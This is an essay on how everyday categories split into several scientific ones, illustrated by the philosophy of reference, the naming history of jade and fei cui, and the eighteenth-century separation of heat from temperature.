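# When one everyday category turns out to be several: jade, heat, disease, memory, the gene, and whether harm and wellbeing could go the same way

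## What it means for a category to split

People often use a single word for what later turns out to be two or more different things. "Hard" is an example. In everyday use it describes things that resist rough treatment, such as stone, iron and oak. Engineers who test materials found that a material can resist one kind of rough treatment but not another. A diamond scratches nearly everything but shatters under a hammer, while a block of rubber dents under a thumb but survives the same blow. Materials scientists therefore ask separately how easily a material can be scratched, dented, broken, reshaped or machined, although "hard" remains the everyday word.

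Jade, heat, consumption, memory and the gene have all split in roughly this way. It is less clear whether words for what is good or bad for someone, such as "wellbeing" and "harm", have begun to split too. If they have, the next questions are whether an AI system that understood the world much better than human science does would split them further, and what would then happen to a goal stated in the old words.

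A folk category is a grouping that people use in ordinary life without a scientific theory behind it. A category, folk or scientific, splits when people replace it, for at least some purposes, with two or more categories that behave differently. These narrower categories are its successors.

People keep categories largely for the inferences they allow. A chemist who has melted a few samples of zinc, for example, knows the temperature at which the next will melt. Support for such inferences is one of the usual criteria for a natural kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world and not human interests. After a category splits, the inferences that matter hold within each new category but fail between them. Researchers usually discover the split through a dissociation, a finding that one ability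 or response changes while another, once thought to be the same, does not.

### Bank, chlorine and phlogiston

A category can split only if people once believed it was one thing. "Bank" means both the edge of a river and a place that keeps money, but nobody ever took these for one thing, so no discovery could have shown that they were two.

The category "chlorine", by contrast, survived the discovery that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms of two weights. Both kinds have seventeen protons, and the number of protons explains how both react, so they are subtypes that share one explanation. But someone who sorts atoms by weight has to keep the two apart and gets little help from the word "chlorine". Whether a division counts as a split or as a mere subtype can depend on what people want to do, which is why the definition includes the words "for at least some purposes".

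Eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies gave off a substance called phlogiston. After Antoine Lavoisier explained burning by oxygen, chemists concluded that there was no such substance. The category was empty, and no successor categories replaced it. When a category splits, however, all its members still exist. Splitting "hard" into several properties, for example, doesn't change the fact that diamonds resist scratching.

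Philosophers have often used "eliminativism" for both of these last two outcomes, though the label is best known from the claim that everyday mental states such as beliefs do not exist. Ramsey (2021), in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, objected to this. Edouard Machery's work on concepts and Paul Griffiths's on emotions are taken to be eliminativist, but Ramsey thinks they are only examples of what he calls category dissolution, which breaks up a grouping without denying that the things in it exist. He finds it ironic that writers who object to putting unlike things under one label have mislabeled their own view. The objection seems right, and it matters outside philosophy too, because finding that memory is several things does not show that nobody remembers anything.

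### When no successor has the better claim

The philosophers of science Henry Taylor and Peter Vickers call the process conceptual fragmentation and set two conditions for it: a term widely assumed to have one meaning turns out to have several, none of them privileged, and researchers adopt different definitions for different theoretical uses.

Chemists have several definitions of "acid." They use whichever suits the reaction and have stopped arguing over which is correct. One definition covers substances that release hydrogen ions in water. Another covers substances that give up a proton to some other substance, with or without water. A third covers substances that accept a pair of electrons, including some that contain no hydrogen. Biologists can likewise define "species" by interbreeding or by descent, though the interbreeding definition doesn't work for organisms that reproduce without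 sex.

Taylor and Vickers also have an account of how this comes about. A word enters a science when researchers know only a fraction of what they will eventually have to explain. Later they meet phenomena that lie close to the old ones without quite matching them, and they stretch the word to fit. In the end one word is doing several jobs, and a definition that suits one job suits another badly. (They expect the process to spread to most scientific concepts.)

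Their definition is too narrow for this report because it requires that no meaning be privileged. English speakers once counted whales as fish. Zoologists separated the two, and "fish" remained the word for cod and herring. Nobody now thinks it applies equally well to whales. This was a split in the ordinary sense, but not fragmentation in Taylor and Vickers' sense. The broader definition covers both "acid" and "fish".

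### Water, and samples that do not match

Whether a laboratory discovery bears on what an ordinary word covers depends on what makes the word apply to something. If "water" applies to anything that fits the description in speakers' heads (clear, wet, good to drink), then chemistry can add facts about water but can never show that people have misapplied the word.

Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, used a thought experiment to argue that what is in a speaker's head does not settle what a word covers. Twin Earth is a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps, which its people call "water", has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, instead of H₂O. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell the two liquids apart. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, a man on Earth and his exact double on Twin Earth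 could have had all the same thoughts about "water". Putnam holds that the man on Earth was still talking about H₂O and his double about XYZ.

On Putnam's account, a set of samples and a relation to them determine what a word covers. Somebody points to a glass and says "this is water". The word then covers whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, meaning any liquid that shares its important physical properties. Finding out whether two things share those properties can take a lot of research, so people can use a word for centuries without knowing what unites the things they apply it to. They can also apply it wrongly. Putnam imagines a piece of metal that would have passed every test for gold in Archimedes' day but that modern chemists can easily tell from gold. Archimedes would have called it gold, and he would have been mistaken, because it lacked the hidden structure of the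 gold around him.

On Putnam's account, someone who defines "water" by pointing at a glass assumes that it holds the same liquid as most of what other speakers call "water". If the glass holds gin, the definition doesn't apply, and some fallback applies instead.

A split upsets that assumption in a way that is harder to repair. The gin is one exception among samples that are otherwise alike. After a split, there are two large groups of samples with an equal claim to the name, so "the same liquid as these" no longer picks out one thing. Putnam says that if H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, it would have been correct to speak of two kinds of water, and he compares this case to jade. If there were so many hidden structures that structure became irrelevant, surface properties would determine what counted as water.

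This verdict is sensible enough, but it has the odd consequence that XYZ on a distant planet is not water, while the same XYZ in Lake Michigan would have been, because it would have been among the samples. It is also not obvious why speakers who discovered the mixture would have to say "two kinds of water", when they could have kept the word for the more common liquid and given the other a new name.

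Putnam also grants that importance is relative to interests. "Water" can mean the chemically pure substance in one setting and whatever is in Lake Michigan in another. He says that if explorers found animals on Mars that looked just like tigers but had a silicon-based chemistry, whether they were tigers would depend on the context. So human purposes already help determine which differences count, before anyone asks what to do with the word. In a related criticism, Brigandt (2005) argues in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change* that causal theories of reference, the family to which Putnam's belongs, are incomplete even for natural-kind words. His example is "homology", the biologists' word for the kind of sameness that links a human arm and a bat's wing.

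### Newton's "mass"

People may use a word for centuries before its category splits, which raises the question of what the word referred to in the meantime. *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (Field, 1973) addresses this question for "mass" as Newtonian physicists used it. On Field's view, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, there is no fact of the matter about which of two later quantities the word stood for. It partially referred to both, a relation called partial reference, but did not determinately refer to either.

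The physics behind it goes as follows. In Newton's mechanics a body has one mass, and that mass does two jobs. It is the same whoever measures it, and it gives the body's momentum when one multiplies it by the velocity. Einstein's special theory of relativity contains no quantity that does both. The rest mass, $m_0$ (Field's "proper mass"), is the same for every observer. The relativistic mass is

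$$m = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $v$ is the body's speed relative to the observer and $c$ is the speed of light. This is the quantity that gives the momentum when one multiplies it by the velocity. A body with a rest mass of one kilogram, moving at six tenths of the speed of light, has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. For a car doing thirty metres a second the two masses differ by about one part in two hundred trillion, so Newton's followers had no chance of noticing that there were two.

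"A full barrel standing in the yard has more mass than the same barrel empty" is true whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass, so it is simply true even if the word refers to both. "A body has the same mass however fast it moves" is true of rest mass but false of relativistic mass. If "mass" refers to one quantity no more than to the other, this second sentence is neither plainly true nor plainly false.

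"Momentum is mass times velocity" is also unsettled, but this sentence is true if "mass" means relativistic mass. Joining these two unsettled sentences with "and" produces a sentence that is false on either reading, because each reading makes one of the two false. This gives the correct result that Newton's mechanics was mistaken, even though the mistake can't be assigned to either sentence alone.

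The historian of science Thomas Kuhn drew a more drastic conclusion from the same example. *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2010) quotes him as saying that the physical referents of Einstein's concepts are by no means identical with those of Newton's, even at low speeds, where one can measure both masses in the same way. This view makes it hard to explain how Newton's followers got so much right about mass. Partial reference avoids this difficulty, because everything they said that holds on both readings of "mass" is still true.

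Norton disagrees with Kuhn for a different reason. He thinks reference is unstable only where many candidate referents lie close together. Suppose a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about five. Dividing gives 10.2, but the number of coins must be whole, so the bag holds ten. When candidates are this far apart, a word can keep its referent even if the theory around it contains a good deal of error. Norton argues on this basis that the standard examples of unstable reference, including "mass", fail. Papineau (1996) argued similarly in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that the definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise but that this does not normally make their reference indeterminate.

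These are good reasons not to see partial reference everywhere, but they have less force against Field's own case. Even with only two candidates, it can be indeterminate which one a word refers to if old usage fits both about equally well. A split reveals that indeterminacy.

### What becomes of the word

Once people know about a split, they have to decide what to do with the old word. They can keep it as an umbrella word for all the successors, as chemists do with "acid". They can reserve it for one successor, as happened with "fish" and largely with "mass", which most physicists now use to mean rest mass. Or they can drop it, as doctors did with "dropsy". It used to be a diagnosis, but doctors now look for the failing heart, liver or kidneys that makes the body swell.

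The remaining possibility is that some members of the category are regrouped with things that were never in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists no longer believe that reptiles form a natural kind. Crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, so anyone who classifies by descent has to group crocodiles with birds and abandon the old boundary around reptiles.

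People can choose different boundaries for the same category at the same time. Gardeners call calla lilies and canna lilies "lilies", though botanists place neither in the genus *Lilium*. The philosopher John Dupré holds that both groupings are legitimate because they serve different interests.

Taylor and Vickers offer two rules for deciding when to drop a term, both of which assume that other things are equal. The case for dropping a term is stronger the more theoretical roles it has, because its meaning is likely to shift a little from role to role and people will talk past one another. The case is also stronger the more an argument depends on the term. The question "Is Pluto a planet?" is the extreme case, since it depends entirely on one word. The rules apply only to a term as used in a particular debate, so it may be right to drop a term from one discussion and keep it in another.

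Their main illustration is a dispute over whether classical electrodynamics, the pre-quantum theory of electric charges and fields, is inconsistent. Mathias Frisch argued that it is, and Gordon Belot and others denied it. Vickers concluded that Frisch and Belot had nearly the same theory in mind, and that the small difference between their versions determined whether the theory was inconsistent. Frisch had explained in print how he was using the word "theory". Taylor and Vickers take this as evidence against the milder remedy of keeping a word and defining it carefully, because readers still bring their own meaning to it.

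One case is weak support for such a general distrust of definitions, and dropping a word has drawbacks. Conix and Chi (2020), in *Against Natural Kind Eliminativism*, agree that usefulness should decide whether to keep a word, but they argue that even a vague word can help researchers begin studying a subject they do not yet understand and can hold together the community that works on it. They quote the philosopher Fiona Cowie, who says that discarding the concept of innateness would leave us unable to think about, and therefore investigate, developmental phenomena that nobody yet fully understands. On this argument, biologists still benefit from having a general concept of species, even though they have more than thirty specific ones. Marc Ereshefsky wanted to remove "species" from biology in 1992, but by 2010 he accepted keeping it, provided that biologists use it carefully.

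The two sides disagree less than they appear to. A loose word is most useful early on, when people are still trying to say what puzzles them. It does harm later, when somebody uses it as a premise, which is where Taylor and Vickers most want to stop using it.

Three questions apply to each case. The first is what held the category together. Its members may have looked alike or had the same use, or the things it was later split into may have nearly always occurred together, as rest mass and relativistic mass do, with almost equal values, at ordinary speeds. The second is what split the category, such as a chemical analysis, a new instrument, or a patient who lost one ability but kept another that had been thought the same. The third is whose purposes decided what happened to the word, because a chemist, a trader and a customs officer can agree on every fact about a stone and still want to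 use its name differently.

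## Jade

"Jade" names two tough stones that people have carved into tools and ornaments for thousands of years. The stones look alike, but a French chemist showed in the nineteenth century that they differ chemically. Philosophers have since used jade as an example of one word that turned out to cover two substances. The usual account omits that Chinese traders already had a separate name for one of the stones, and that Europeans first used their word for one stone and later shifted it to the other without anybody noticing.

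One kind of jade, nephrite, is a rock made of tiny fibres of tremolite, Ca₂Mg₅Si₈O₂₂(OH)₂, or of actinolite, which has iron in place of some of the magnesium. Both minerals are amphiboles. The other kind, jadeite, NaAlSi₂O₆, belongs to a different mineral family, the pyroxenes. In the comparison below, the nephrite measurements come from *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle* (Hughes, Leelawatanasuk and colleagues, 2012), and the jadeite measurements come from *Broken Bangle* (Liu, Hughes and colleagues, 2025), a history of jade's names.

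| | Nephrite | Jadeite |
|---|---|---|
| Family | amphibole | pyroxene |
| Density (g/cm³) | about 2.95 | 3.24–3.43, average 3.34 |
| Refractive index (how strongly it bends light) | about 1.61 | 1.64–1.69 |
| Hardness (Mohs scale) | slightly lower than jadeite | 6.5–7 |

A jadeite bangle the same size as a 50-gram nephrite one would weigh about 57 grams. A buyer with a balance and a bowl of water could measure the difference in density, but few would notice it just by holding the bangle. Polished jadeite has a glassier shine, while nephrite looks waxy. Even experienced people can misjudge white or green stones by eye. Three of the 2012 paper's authors bought eight white pebbles and a carving in a Guangzhou market. Laboratory tests confirmed the carving and two of the pebbles as nephrite, but several of the other pebbles were glass.

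Jadeite and nephrite look alike, but their toughness gave carvers a better reason to group them. Large single crystals often split along flat planes, but both jades are masses of tiny interlocking crystals, which make it hard for a crack to spread. A carver can therefore cut thin walls and fine detail into either stone without breaking it. Nephrite is tougher, although jadeite is harder to scratch.

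### How the name moved

The word "jade" originally referred to jadeite. In the sixteenth century, Spaniards in Mexico and Central America saw people wearing beads of a green stone called *chalchihuitl* in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. Nicolás Monardes, a physician in Seville who never crossed the Atlantic, wrote in 1565 that people there used the stone against kidney disease. He called it *piedra de la yjada*, "stone of the flank". Liu and colleagues looked for direct evidence that the Aztecs had told the Spanish of any such use but found none. A Latin translation of 1574 called the stone *lapis nephriticus*, from the Greek for kidney, the source of the word "nephrite". French writers turned *yjada* into *l'ejade*, and by 1667 somebody had misread that as *le jade*.

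By the middle of the seventeenth century the American supply had disappeared. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *Jade by Any Other Name*, Europeans forgot the material but kept the name, which they applied to the carvings arriving from China. The traditional Chinese carving stone was nephrite. The European names "jade" and "nephrite" therefore both originally referred to the American stone, which was not nephrite.

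In 1846 the French chemist Alexis Damour published an analysis of white "oriental jade", using a piece from India. In a passage of the paper that Liu and colleagues reprint, he mentions two earlier analyses, by Karsten and Rammelsberg, whose results disagreed, and proposes classifying the stone as "compact tremolite". The passage contradicts two claims: that he was the first to analyse nephrite, which gemmologists often say, and that he named it, which Liu and colleagues also say. The name *nephrit* was already in print in the 1770s, according to the historical timeline in the *Jade Guide* (2026) from CIBJO, the World Jewellery Confederation.

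Damour wrote that "jade" was a generic name for several tough, compact substances that few people had studied. He listed three types and judged from their appearance that two of them were mixtures of minerals. So at least one mineralogist thought jade was more than one substance seventeen years before the discovery that supposedly showed this.

That discovery came after British and French troops looted the Summer Palace outside Beijing in 1860 and bright green carvings began to reach Paris. Damour wanted to know whether the green jade differed from the white in anything besides colour. He found that it did, and in 1863 he named the green stone *jadéite*. He put it in the wrong mineral family, the wernerites, and mineralogists took decades to move it to the pyroxenes. His main result still held, because he needed only to show that the green stone was not an amphibole.

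The collector Charles Hardinge complained in 1961 that the new name, "jadeite," sounds like an imitation of something finer, even though jadeite was the stone from which the word "jade" came.

### The kingfisher stone

The old Chinese word *yu* is usually translated as "jade", but it covers much more than the English word. CIBJO defines it as any mineral aggregate that is beautiful, rare, durable, tough and fit for carving. Agate, turquoise and lapis lazuli can all be *yu*. For centuries the most admired kind was the white nephrite of Khotan (Hetian in Chinese), in what is now Xinjiang.

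The green pyroxene stone came from Burma. Its Chinese name, *fei cui*, is also the name of the kingfisher and was used for the bird first. People also used the name for some ornamental stone long before the Burmese trade grew. In the eleventh century, the scholar Ouyang Xiu wrote that an old palace retainer had recognised one of his vessels as *fei cui*, but Liu and colleagues think this was probably a different material from today's. An old use of the name therefore does not show that the writer meant Burmese jade.

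Lotus Gemology's *From Baoshi to Fei Cui* (2026), an essay on the gem trade between Burma and Qing China, makes the most detailed case for when Burmese jade was first called *fei cui*. It collects the names that Chinese writers used for Burmese stones from 1455 onwards. Around 1475 they wrote of "green *yu*", and by the end of the Ming dynasty in 1644 they had tried about ten names, most of which mention the colour. The essay argues that the historian Ni Tui, who arrived in the border province of Yunnan in 1715, was the first to apply *fei cui* to Burmese jade, in a work of 1719.

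Ni Tui's passage is weaker evidence than its precise date suggests. It lists *baoshi* (rubies, sapphires and similar gems) by colour, with *fei cui* among the blue stones and other names for the green ones, so he may have meant a blue stone other than jade. He could also have meant jade, because Chinese colour words do not divide blue from green where English does, and the kingfisher is turquoise.

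The evidence from later in the century is much firmer. A description from around 1763 of the market at Dali, in western Yunnan, lists *fei cui* with amber and other Burmese goods. By 1771 the name was in regular use for Burmese jade. Even on this more cautious dating, Chinese speakers had a separate name for the stone about ninety years before Damour did.

They also priced the Burmese stone separately. Wu Daxun, an official in Yunnan between 1772 and 1782, divided it into three classes and wrote that the best green *fei cui* was worth as much as *baoshi*. He wanted the green parts to be as deep in colour as possible and the rest of the stone to be as white as possible. The scholar Ji Yun, writing between 1789 and 1798, recalled that people had once thought of *fei cui* as just a stone and added "jade" to its name only as a suffix, but said it now cost far more than "genuine jade", meaning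 the Khotan stone. Neither writer gives a figure in silver, so their remarks show how buyers ranked the stones but not how much the prices differed.

Ordinary people had therefore already made much of the distinction. They separated the stones by origin, colour and price, but did not know why the stones differed. Damour learned the Chinese name, which he spelled *fy-tse*, from a Chinese merchant in Paris, and published it in 1865. The merchant also told him that the stone came from a mountain in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, but gemmologists know of no deposit of it anywhere in China.

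Chemistry also allowed people to recognise the same material in distant places. In 1866 the American geologist Raphael Pumpelly identified *fei cui* with jadeite. He added that the *chalchihuitl* of the ancient Mexicans, which he had seen in a mask in a London museum, was apparently the same mineral. Chinese traders distinguished Burmese stone from Khotan stone, but they had no reason to group Burmese stone with Mexican beads.

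### Did anyone discover that jade was two things?

Putnam used jade as a real counterpart to his Twin Earth story and remarked in passing that "the Chinese do not recognize a difference". This is false if it means that they had no separate name for jadeite. It is closer to the truth if "jade" means *yu*, since jadeite and nephrite are both *yu*, but *yu* also includes turquoise and covers far more than two minerals. The mistranslation is easy to make, and even China's 1993 national gem standard translated *yu* as "jade".

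The philosopher Joseph LaPorte examined the history more closely and drew a different lesson. In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), he argues that scientists make a sentence like "whales are mammals, not fish" true by refining the meaning of its words. Earlier speakers' words were too vague to settle the question, so scientists do not discover that the sentence was true all along. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, LaPorte thinks the Chinese were in the position of visitors to Twin Earth, because they knew nephrite and then met a similar stone with a different structure. On Putnam's theory, they should have refused to call the new stone jade. They extended the word to cover it after a period of debate, and LaPorte thinks refusing would have been equally correct.

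Ji Yun's recollection supports part of this, because it describes a stone that people had once hardly counted as jade and later prized above the traditional kind. But "extended" is doubtful, because writers had been calling Burmese stone "green *yu*" since about 1475, and *yu* had never been restricted to nephrite. One of China's traditional "four great jades" is a rock from Dushan that contains neither nephrite nor jadeite, and another is turquoise. People could apply such a broad word to a new carving stone without deciding whether hidden structure mattered. In Ji Yun's account, the open question seems to have been whether the new stone deserved the same rank as the stone from Khotan. He still called the Khotan stone the genuine one after it had become the cheaper of the two.

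The European half of the history is better evidence for LaPorte. Damour's analyses did not require "jade" to go on covering both minerals. Jewellers could have kept the word for nephrite, as speakers kept "fish" for cod and herring, or returned it to the stone the Spaniards had named, but they kept it for both. A reviewer of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says that the experts "simply decided" that jade was a pair of natural kinds, and that nobody encouraged the public to change how it used the word.

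LaPorte also compares topaz with ruby to show that a shared structure does not determine what a word applies to either. "Topaz" once meant only a yellow stone, and people extended it to blue stones of the same mineral. Ruby is red corundum, but jewellers call blue corundum sapphire.

Field's idea of partial reference describes the European word before 1863 fairly well. Europeans had applied "jade" to American jadeite and then to Chinese nephrite. "Jade is tough" was true of both stones, but "Jade contains sodium" was true only of jadeite, and nothing in earlier usage settled which stone counted as jade.

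Ian Hacking's *The contingencies of ambiguity* (2007) objected to the history that philosophers had been relying on and traced the names back to their sources. Hughes and colleagues, citing the article, credit him with the point that the Mesoamerican jade was jadeite. They also quote his account of how the Swedish geologist Axel von Cronstedt turned *lapis nephriticus* into "Nephrit" in 1758. Hacking thinks mineralogists probably had samples of nephrite by then, but he is not certain. If he is right, there was no first naming in which Europeans pointed at nephrite, called it jade, and only later met a second stone. The word came from a Spanish medical rumour and a French misreading, before any chemist had examined what it named.

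Hacking also partly defends Putnam against LaPorte. *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same* (Hacking 2007) contrasts Putnam with Saul Kripke, whose theory of names people usually pair with his. Kripke's kinds have essences, whereas Putnam's depend partly on interests, so a carver who cares about toughness and polish can treat nephrite and jadeite as the same stuff without making a mistake. The defence works, but if interests can go either way, the two stones' hidden structures no longer settle by themselves what "jade" covers, which is most of what LaPorte wanted to show.

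Longy (2018), in *Do we need two notions of natural kind*, argues that jade never stopped being a kind. She distinguishes scientific kinds from common ones and argues that the existing accounts of jade are inconsistent. She says that "jade" today still functions as the name of a natural kind by the standard theory's own principles. A newly found stone that fitted the usual description of jade would not automatically count as jade, whereas it would if the word were shorthand for that description. She also holds that the category is useful for inference and explanation.

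Someone who knows only that a stone is jade can expect it to survive fine carving and take a good polish. The two stones called jade, jadeite and nephrite, are both tough because their crystals interlock tightly. To infer a stone's density, composition or place of origin, one has to know which of the two it is.

The boundary of jade is a harder problem for her. At Xiuyan, in north-eastern China, nephrite grows in contact with serpentine, a different mineral, and one carving may contain both. Liu and colleagues note that by gemmological convention, which here follows the chemistry, only the nephrite part is jade. If jade is a common kind that reflects what carvers do with it, it is odd that its boundary can run through a single carving. *Yu* fits that description better than "jade" as Western gemmologists now define it.

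Longy also treats "jade" as having been used like an ordinary kind word until the 1860s. But in 1846 Damour described it as a generic name for several substances, which counts against this, at least for mineralogists.

### Three pyroxenes in one stone

Gemmologists later had to redraw the categories again. In 1930 the mineralogist Alfred Lacroix pointed out that what jewellers called jadeite was a rock containing varying amounts of the mineral jadeite. Gemmologists took little notice. In 1984 Ouyang Chiu Mei, a gemmologist in Hong Kong, reported that Burmese *fei cui* could contain a second pyroxene, kosmochlor, and in 1998 other researchers identified a third, omphacite. Kosmochlor, NaCrSi₂O₆, is jadeite with chromium in place of aluminium. Omphacite has calcium in place of some of the sodium, and magnesium and iron in place of some of the aluminium. Kosmochlor is denser than jadeite, at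 3.51 to 3.60, and omphacite is slightly less dense, at 3.16 to 3.23.

The three grade into one another, often within a single gem. Liu and colleagues tested a fine green stone, domed on both sides, with infrared light. The top gave the spectrum of jadeite, the bottom that of omphacite, and the side something in between. Electron microscope images showed that the surface was mostly omphacite, with small veins and patches of jadeite. A laboratory that tested only one spot could have certified the stone as either mineral. Liu and colleagues also found that a bead, probably from the Qing court, was mainly omphacite. So not all the *fei cui* that Chinese buyers prized in Damour's time was jadeite.

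A group led by Leander Franz proposed in 2014 that laboratories test at least twenty points on a stone and name it after the most common mineral. Liu and colleagues object that some grains are smaller than the testing beam, that the surface may not represent the interior, and that a reliable answer would require sawing the gem. They want laboratories to call the whole group of stones *fei cui*, just as jewellers call a stone "lapis lazuli" without measuring how much of each mineral it contains.

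The argument is reasonable, but its authors wrote the book to campaign for the name, and a large *fei cui* dealer was among its sponsors. The gemmologist B. W. Anderson had made the case against such reforms in 1953, when he said that a name could be historically or logically incorrect as long as its meaning was clear. "Jadeite" met that test well enough while everyone believed the stone was jadeite, but it is less clear as a name for a gem that is mostly omphacite.

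The rules now differ by place. China's national standard added *fei cui* to its English terms in 2003, and in 2016 Hong Kong adopted *fei cui* as the name for the rock, dropping the three mineral names. Elsewhere, some laboratories report "jadeite jade" or "omphacite jade", while others write only *fei cui* because their market prefers it or because they cannot determine the mineral proportions. CIBJO, in a version of its guide dated September 2026, takes no side and says neither practice is unfair trading. One of its concerns is that a full analysis can be prohibitively expensive for a cheap stone.

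The same guide limits the English word "jade" to stones made mainly of jadeite or nephrite, yet it also has an entry for "omphacite jade". If its definitions are read strictly, the Qing bead is *fei cui* but not jade.

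## Heat and temperature

People once treated heat and temperature as one quantity. Mineralogists who split "jade" could sort stones into two groups, but the distinction between heat and temperature doesn't divide objects this way, because every object has a temperature and can take in or give off heat. A thermometer measures temperature, which determines which way heat flows when two objects touch. The heat needed to warm an object depends on its size and material as well as on the rise in temperature. A bath at 40 °C is cooler than a cup of tea at 80 °C, but heating the bath takes far more fuel.

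Physicists call an amount of heat an extensive quantity, meaning that it adds up. Warming two cups of water by ten degrees takes twice as much heat as warming one. Temperature is an intensive quantity and does not add up. Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, gives the example of pouring a cup of water at 80 °F into a cup at 100 °F, which produces water at 90 °F, not 180 °F. She also points out that modern physics has no concept that covers both quantities. "Heat" therefore could not become an umbrella word as "acid" did, and a physicist who gives a figure must specify whether it is a temperature or an amount of heat.

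### One thermal quantity in Florence

The Accademia del Cimento, or "academy of experiment", was a small group active in Florence from 1657 to 1667. Its patrons, the Medici brothers Prince Leopold and Grand Duke Ferdinand II, both took part in the experiments. Fenby's history of heat measurement, *Heat* (1987), credits Ferdinand with the sealed liquid-in-glass thermometer. The academy's scales were rough but usable. According to Museo Galileo's *Thermometric scales of the Accademia del Cimento*, the academy's 50-degree thermometer read 13.5 in melting ice and nearly always reached about 40 in the summer sun.

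The members of the Accademia del Cimento mostly studied what heat and cold do to things. They observed that solids expand when heated and that water expands when it freezes, and they weighed hot and cold objects to find out whether heat had weight. They also set a concave glass in front of 500 pounds of ice, with a thermometer at its focus. University of Oxford's *An experiment in the Accademia del Cimento* explains that they wanted to know whether cold travels in rays that the glass could reflect and concentrate, like the sun's rays. A physicist today would say that the thermometer radiates more heat towards the ice than it gets back, so cold doesn't have to travel.

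In the 1983 chapter *When Heat and Temperature Were One*, the psychologists Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey examine how the academicians reasoned. They attribute to the group a theory that Carey calls source-recipient, in which a source, such as a fire or a block of ice, acts on a recipient, such as the alcohol in a thermometer. The theory's only thermal variable was "degree of heat", which had both a strength that caused effects and an intensity that people could feel. Modern readers can tell from context that the term sometimes meant temperature and sometimes amount of heat.

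With only this variable, the academicians could not ask how much heat it takes to warm a pound of water by one degree, or whether a pound of iron takes the same amount. Both questions treat heat and temperature as separate quantities, and answering them requires a unit of heat other than the degree.

The use of one word where physicists now use two does not prove that there was only one concept. Carey considers two other explanations. The academicians might have lacked one of the modern concepts altogether, or they might have had both and believed, wrongly, that the two quantities always rise and fall together. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, propose a way to tell. If a concept is undivided, its components never explain different phenomena or appear in separate laws, and nobody has any explicit belief about how they are related. The academicians thought that heat makes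 water boil, which is part of the later concept of heat, and that hot things feel hot, which is part of the later concept of temperature. But they gave these two ideas no separate work to do. (Smith and colleagues follow Thomas Kuhn in denying that such a concept is vague or muddled in itself. It works in its own theory like any other concept, and confusion arises only when people apply it to certain phenomena.)

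Fenby describes some measurements from 1667 that the academy left out of its book. To find "the degree of heat that keeps tin melted", members put molten tin into water and measured how much the water warmed. Fenby calls this and two similar trials the first calorimetric measurements (measurements of amounts of heat) he knows of. But the stated aim was to find a degree, and the warming of the water depends on how much tin went in as well as how hot it was. The academicians seem to have moved from degree of heat to amount of heat without noticing. Wiser and Carey would expect this, even though the measurements seem at first to count against them.

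Another of Fenby's examples is harder to fit into their account. The academicians explained that a thermometer left in sunlight settles at a steady reading because it gains as much heat as it loses. This treats heat as an amount that can enter and leave while the temperature stays constant. But it is a single remark, and it did not lead the academicians to define a second quantity.

Speaking of one theory for the whole group is also a simplification. Boschiero uses unpublished letters and manuscripts in *Natural philosophical contention inside the Accademia del Cimento* to argue that members designed experiments they could interpret in support of their own views of nature. Still, people can disagree about what heat is without suspecting that it is two quantities.

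The computer scientist John McCarthy (1983) raised a different difficulty in a letter to Carey. The 1983 chapter had said that, if only one substance was involved, it did not matter whether one thought of heat, temperature or some blend of the two as passing between the parts of a mixture. McCarthy replied that it matters as soon as the amounts differ. For example, 1 kg of water at 80 °C and 3 kg at 20 °C settle at 35 °C. The hot water loses 45 degrees and the cold water gains only 15, so what passes between them is not temperature. McCarthy asked how the academicians had stayed confused when everyone knows that a splash of cold water hardly cools a full pot of hot water.

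Part of the answer may be that they mostly studied the effects of heat on one body and paid less attention to how two bodies share it. People can also know what a splash of cold water does without having any quantity that explains it. McCarthy asked because he worked on artificial intelligence. He believed all concepts outside mathematics are somewhat confused, so intelligent programs would have to reason with confused concepts and revise them when the confusion was discovered.

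### Black's mercury and water

Joseph Black, who taught chemistry at Glasgow and then Edinburgh, distinguished heat from temperature around 1760. He published nothing on heat, and his lectures appeared in 1803, after his death, in an edition by his former pupil John Robison. Fenby warns that Robison's prejudices affected the edition and recommends students' notes instead. The published wording may therefore not always be Black's.

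In *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry*, Black begins with the observation that metal, wood, wool and water, left long enough in an unheated room, all give the same thermometer reading. Only thermometers could have revealed this. The Dutch professors Herman Boerhaave and Pieter van Musschenbroek had concluded from it that a cubic foot of gold, of air and of feathers must contain equal amounts of heat. Black objected that they had confused the quantity of heat in a body with its strength or intensity.

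Black's evidence came from an experiment Daniel Fahrenheit had done decades earlier, at Boerhaave's request, by mixing water and mercury at different temperatures. Black illustrated the result with round numbers. The "measures" here are equal volumes, and the temperatures are in degrees Fahrenheit.

| Water | Mercury | Mixture | Change in water | Change in mercury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 measure at 100 | 1 measure at 150 | 120 | +20 | −30 |
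| 1 measure at 150 | 1 measure at 100 | 130 | −20 | +30 |
| 2 measures at 100 | 3 measures at 150 | 125 | +25 | −25 |

Equal volumes of water at 100 and 150 degrees would reach 125 degrees when mixed. With mercury in place of the hotter water, the mixture reaches only 120. Black assumed that the water gained exactly the heat that the mercury lost. If so, the heat that warms the water by 20 degrees changes the temperature of the same volume of mercury by 30, and the mercury has two-thirds of the water's capacity for heat. Modern physicists usually compare equal masses, and define a substance's specific heat as the heat that raises one kilogram of it by one degree.

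Heat escaping during the mixing cannot explain the second row, though someone who believed in a single quantity might have suggested it. There the water starts as the hotter liquid and the mixture ends up above the midpoint, whereas escaping heat could only have lowered the mixture's temperature.

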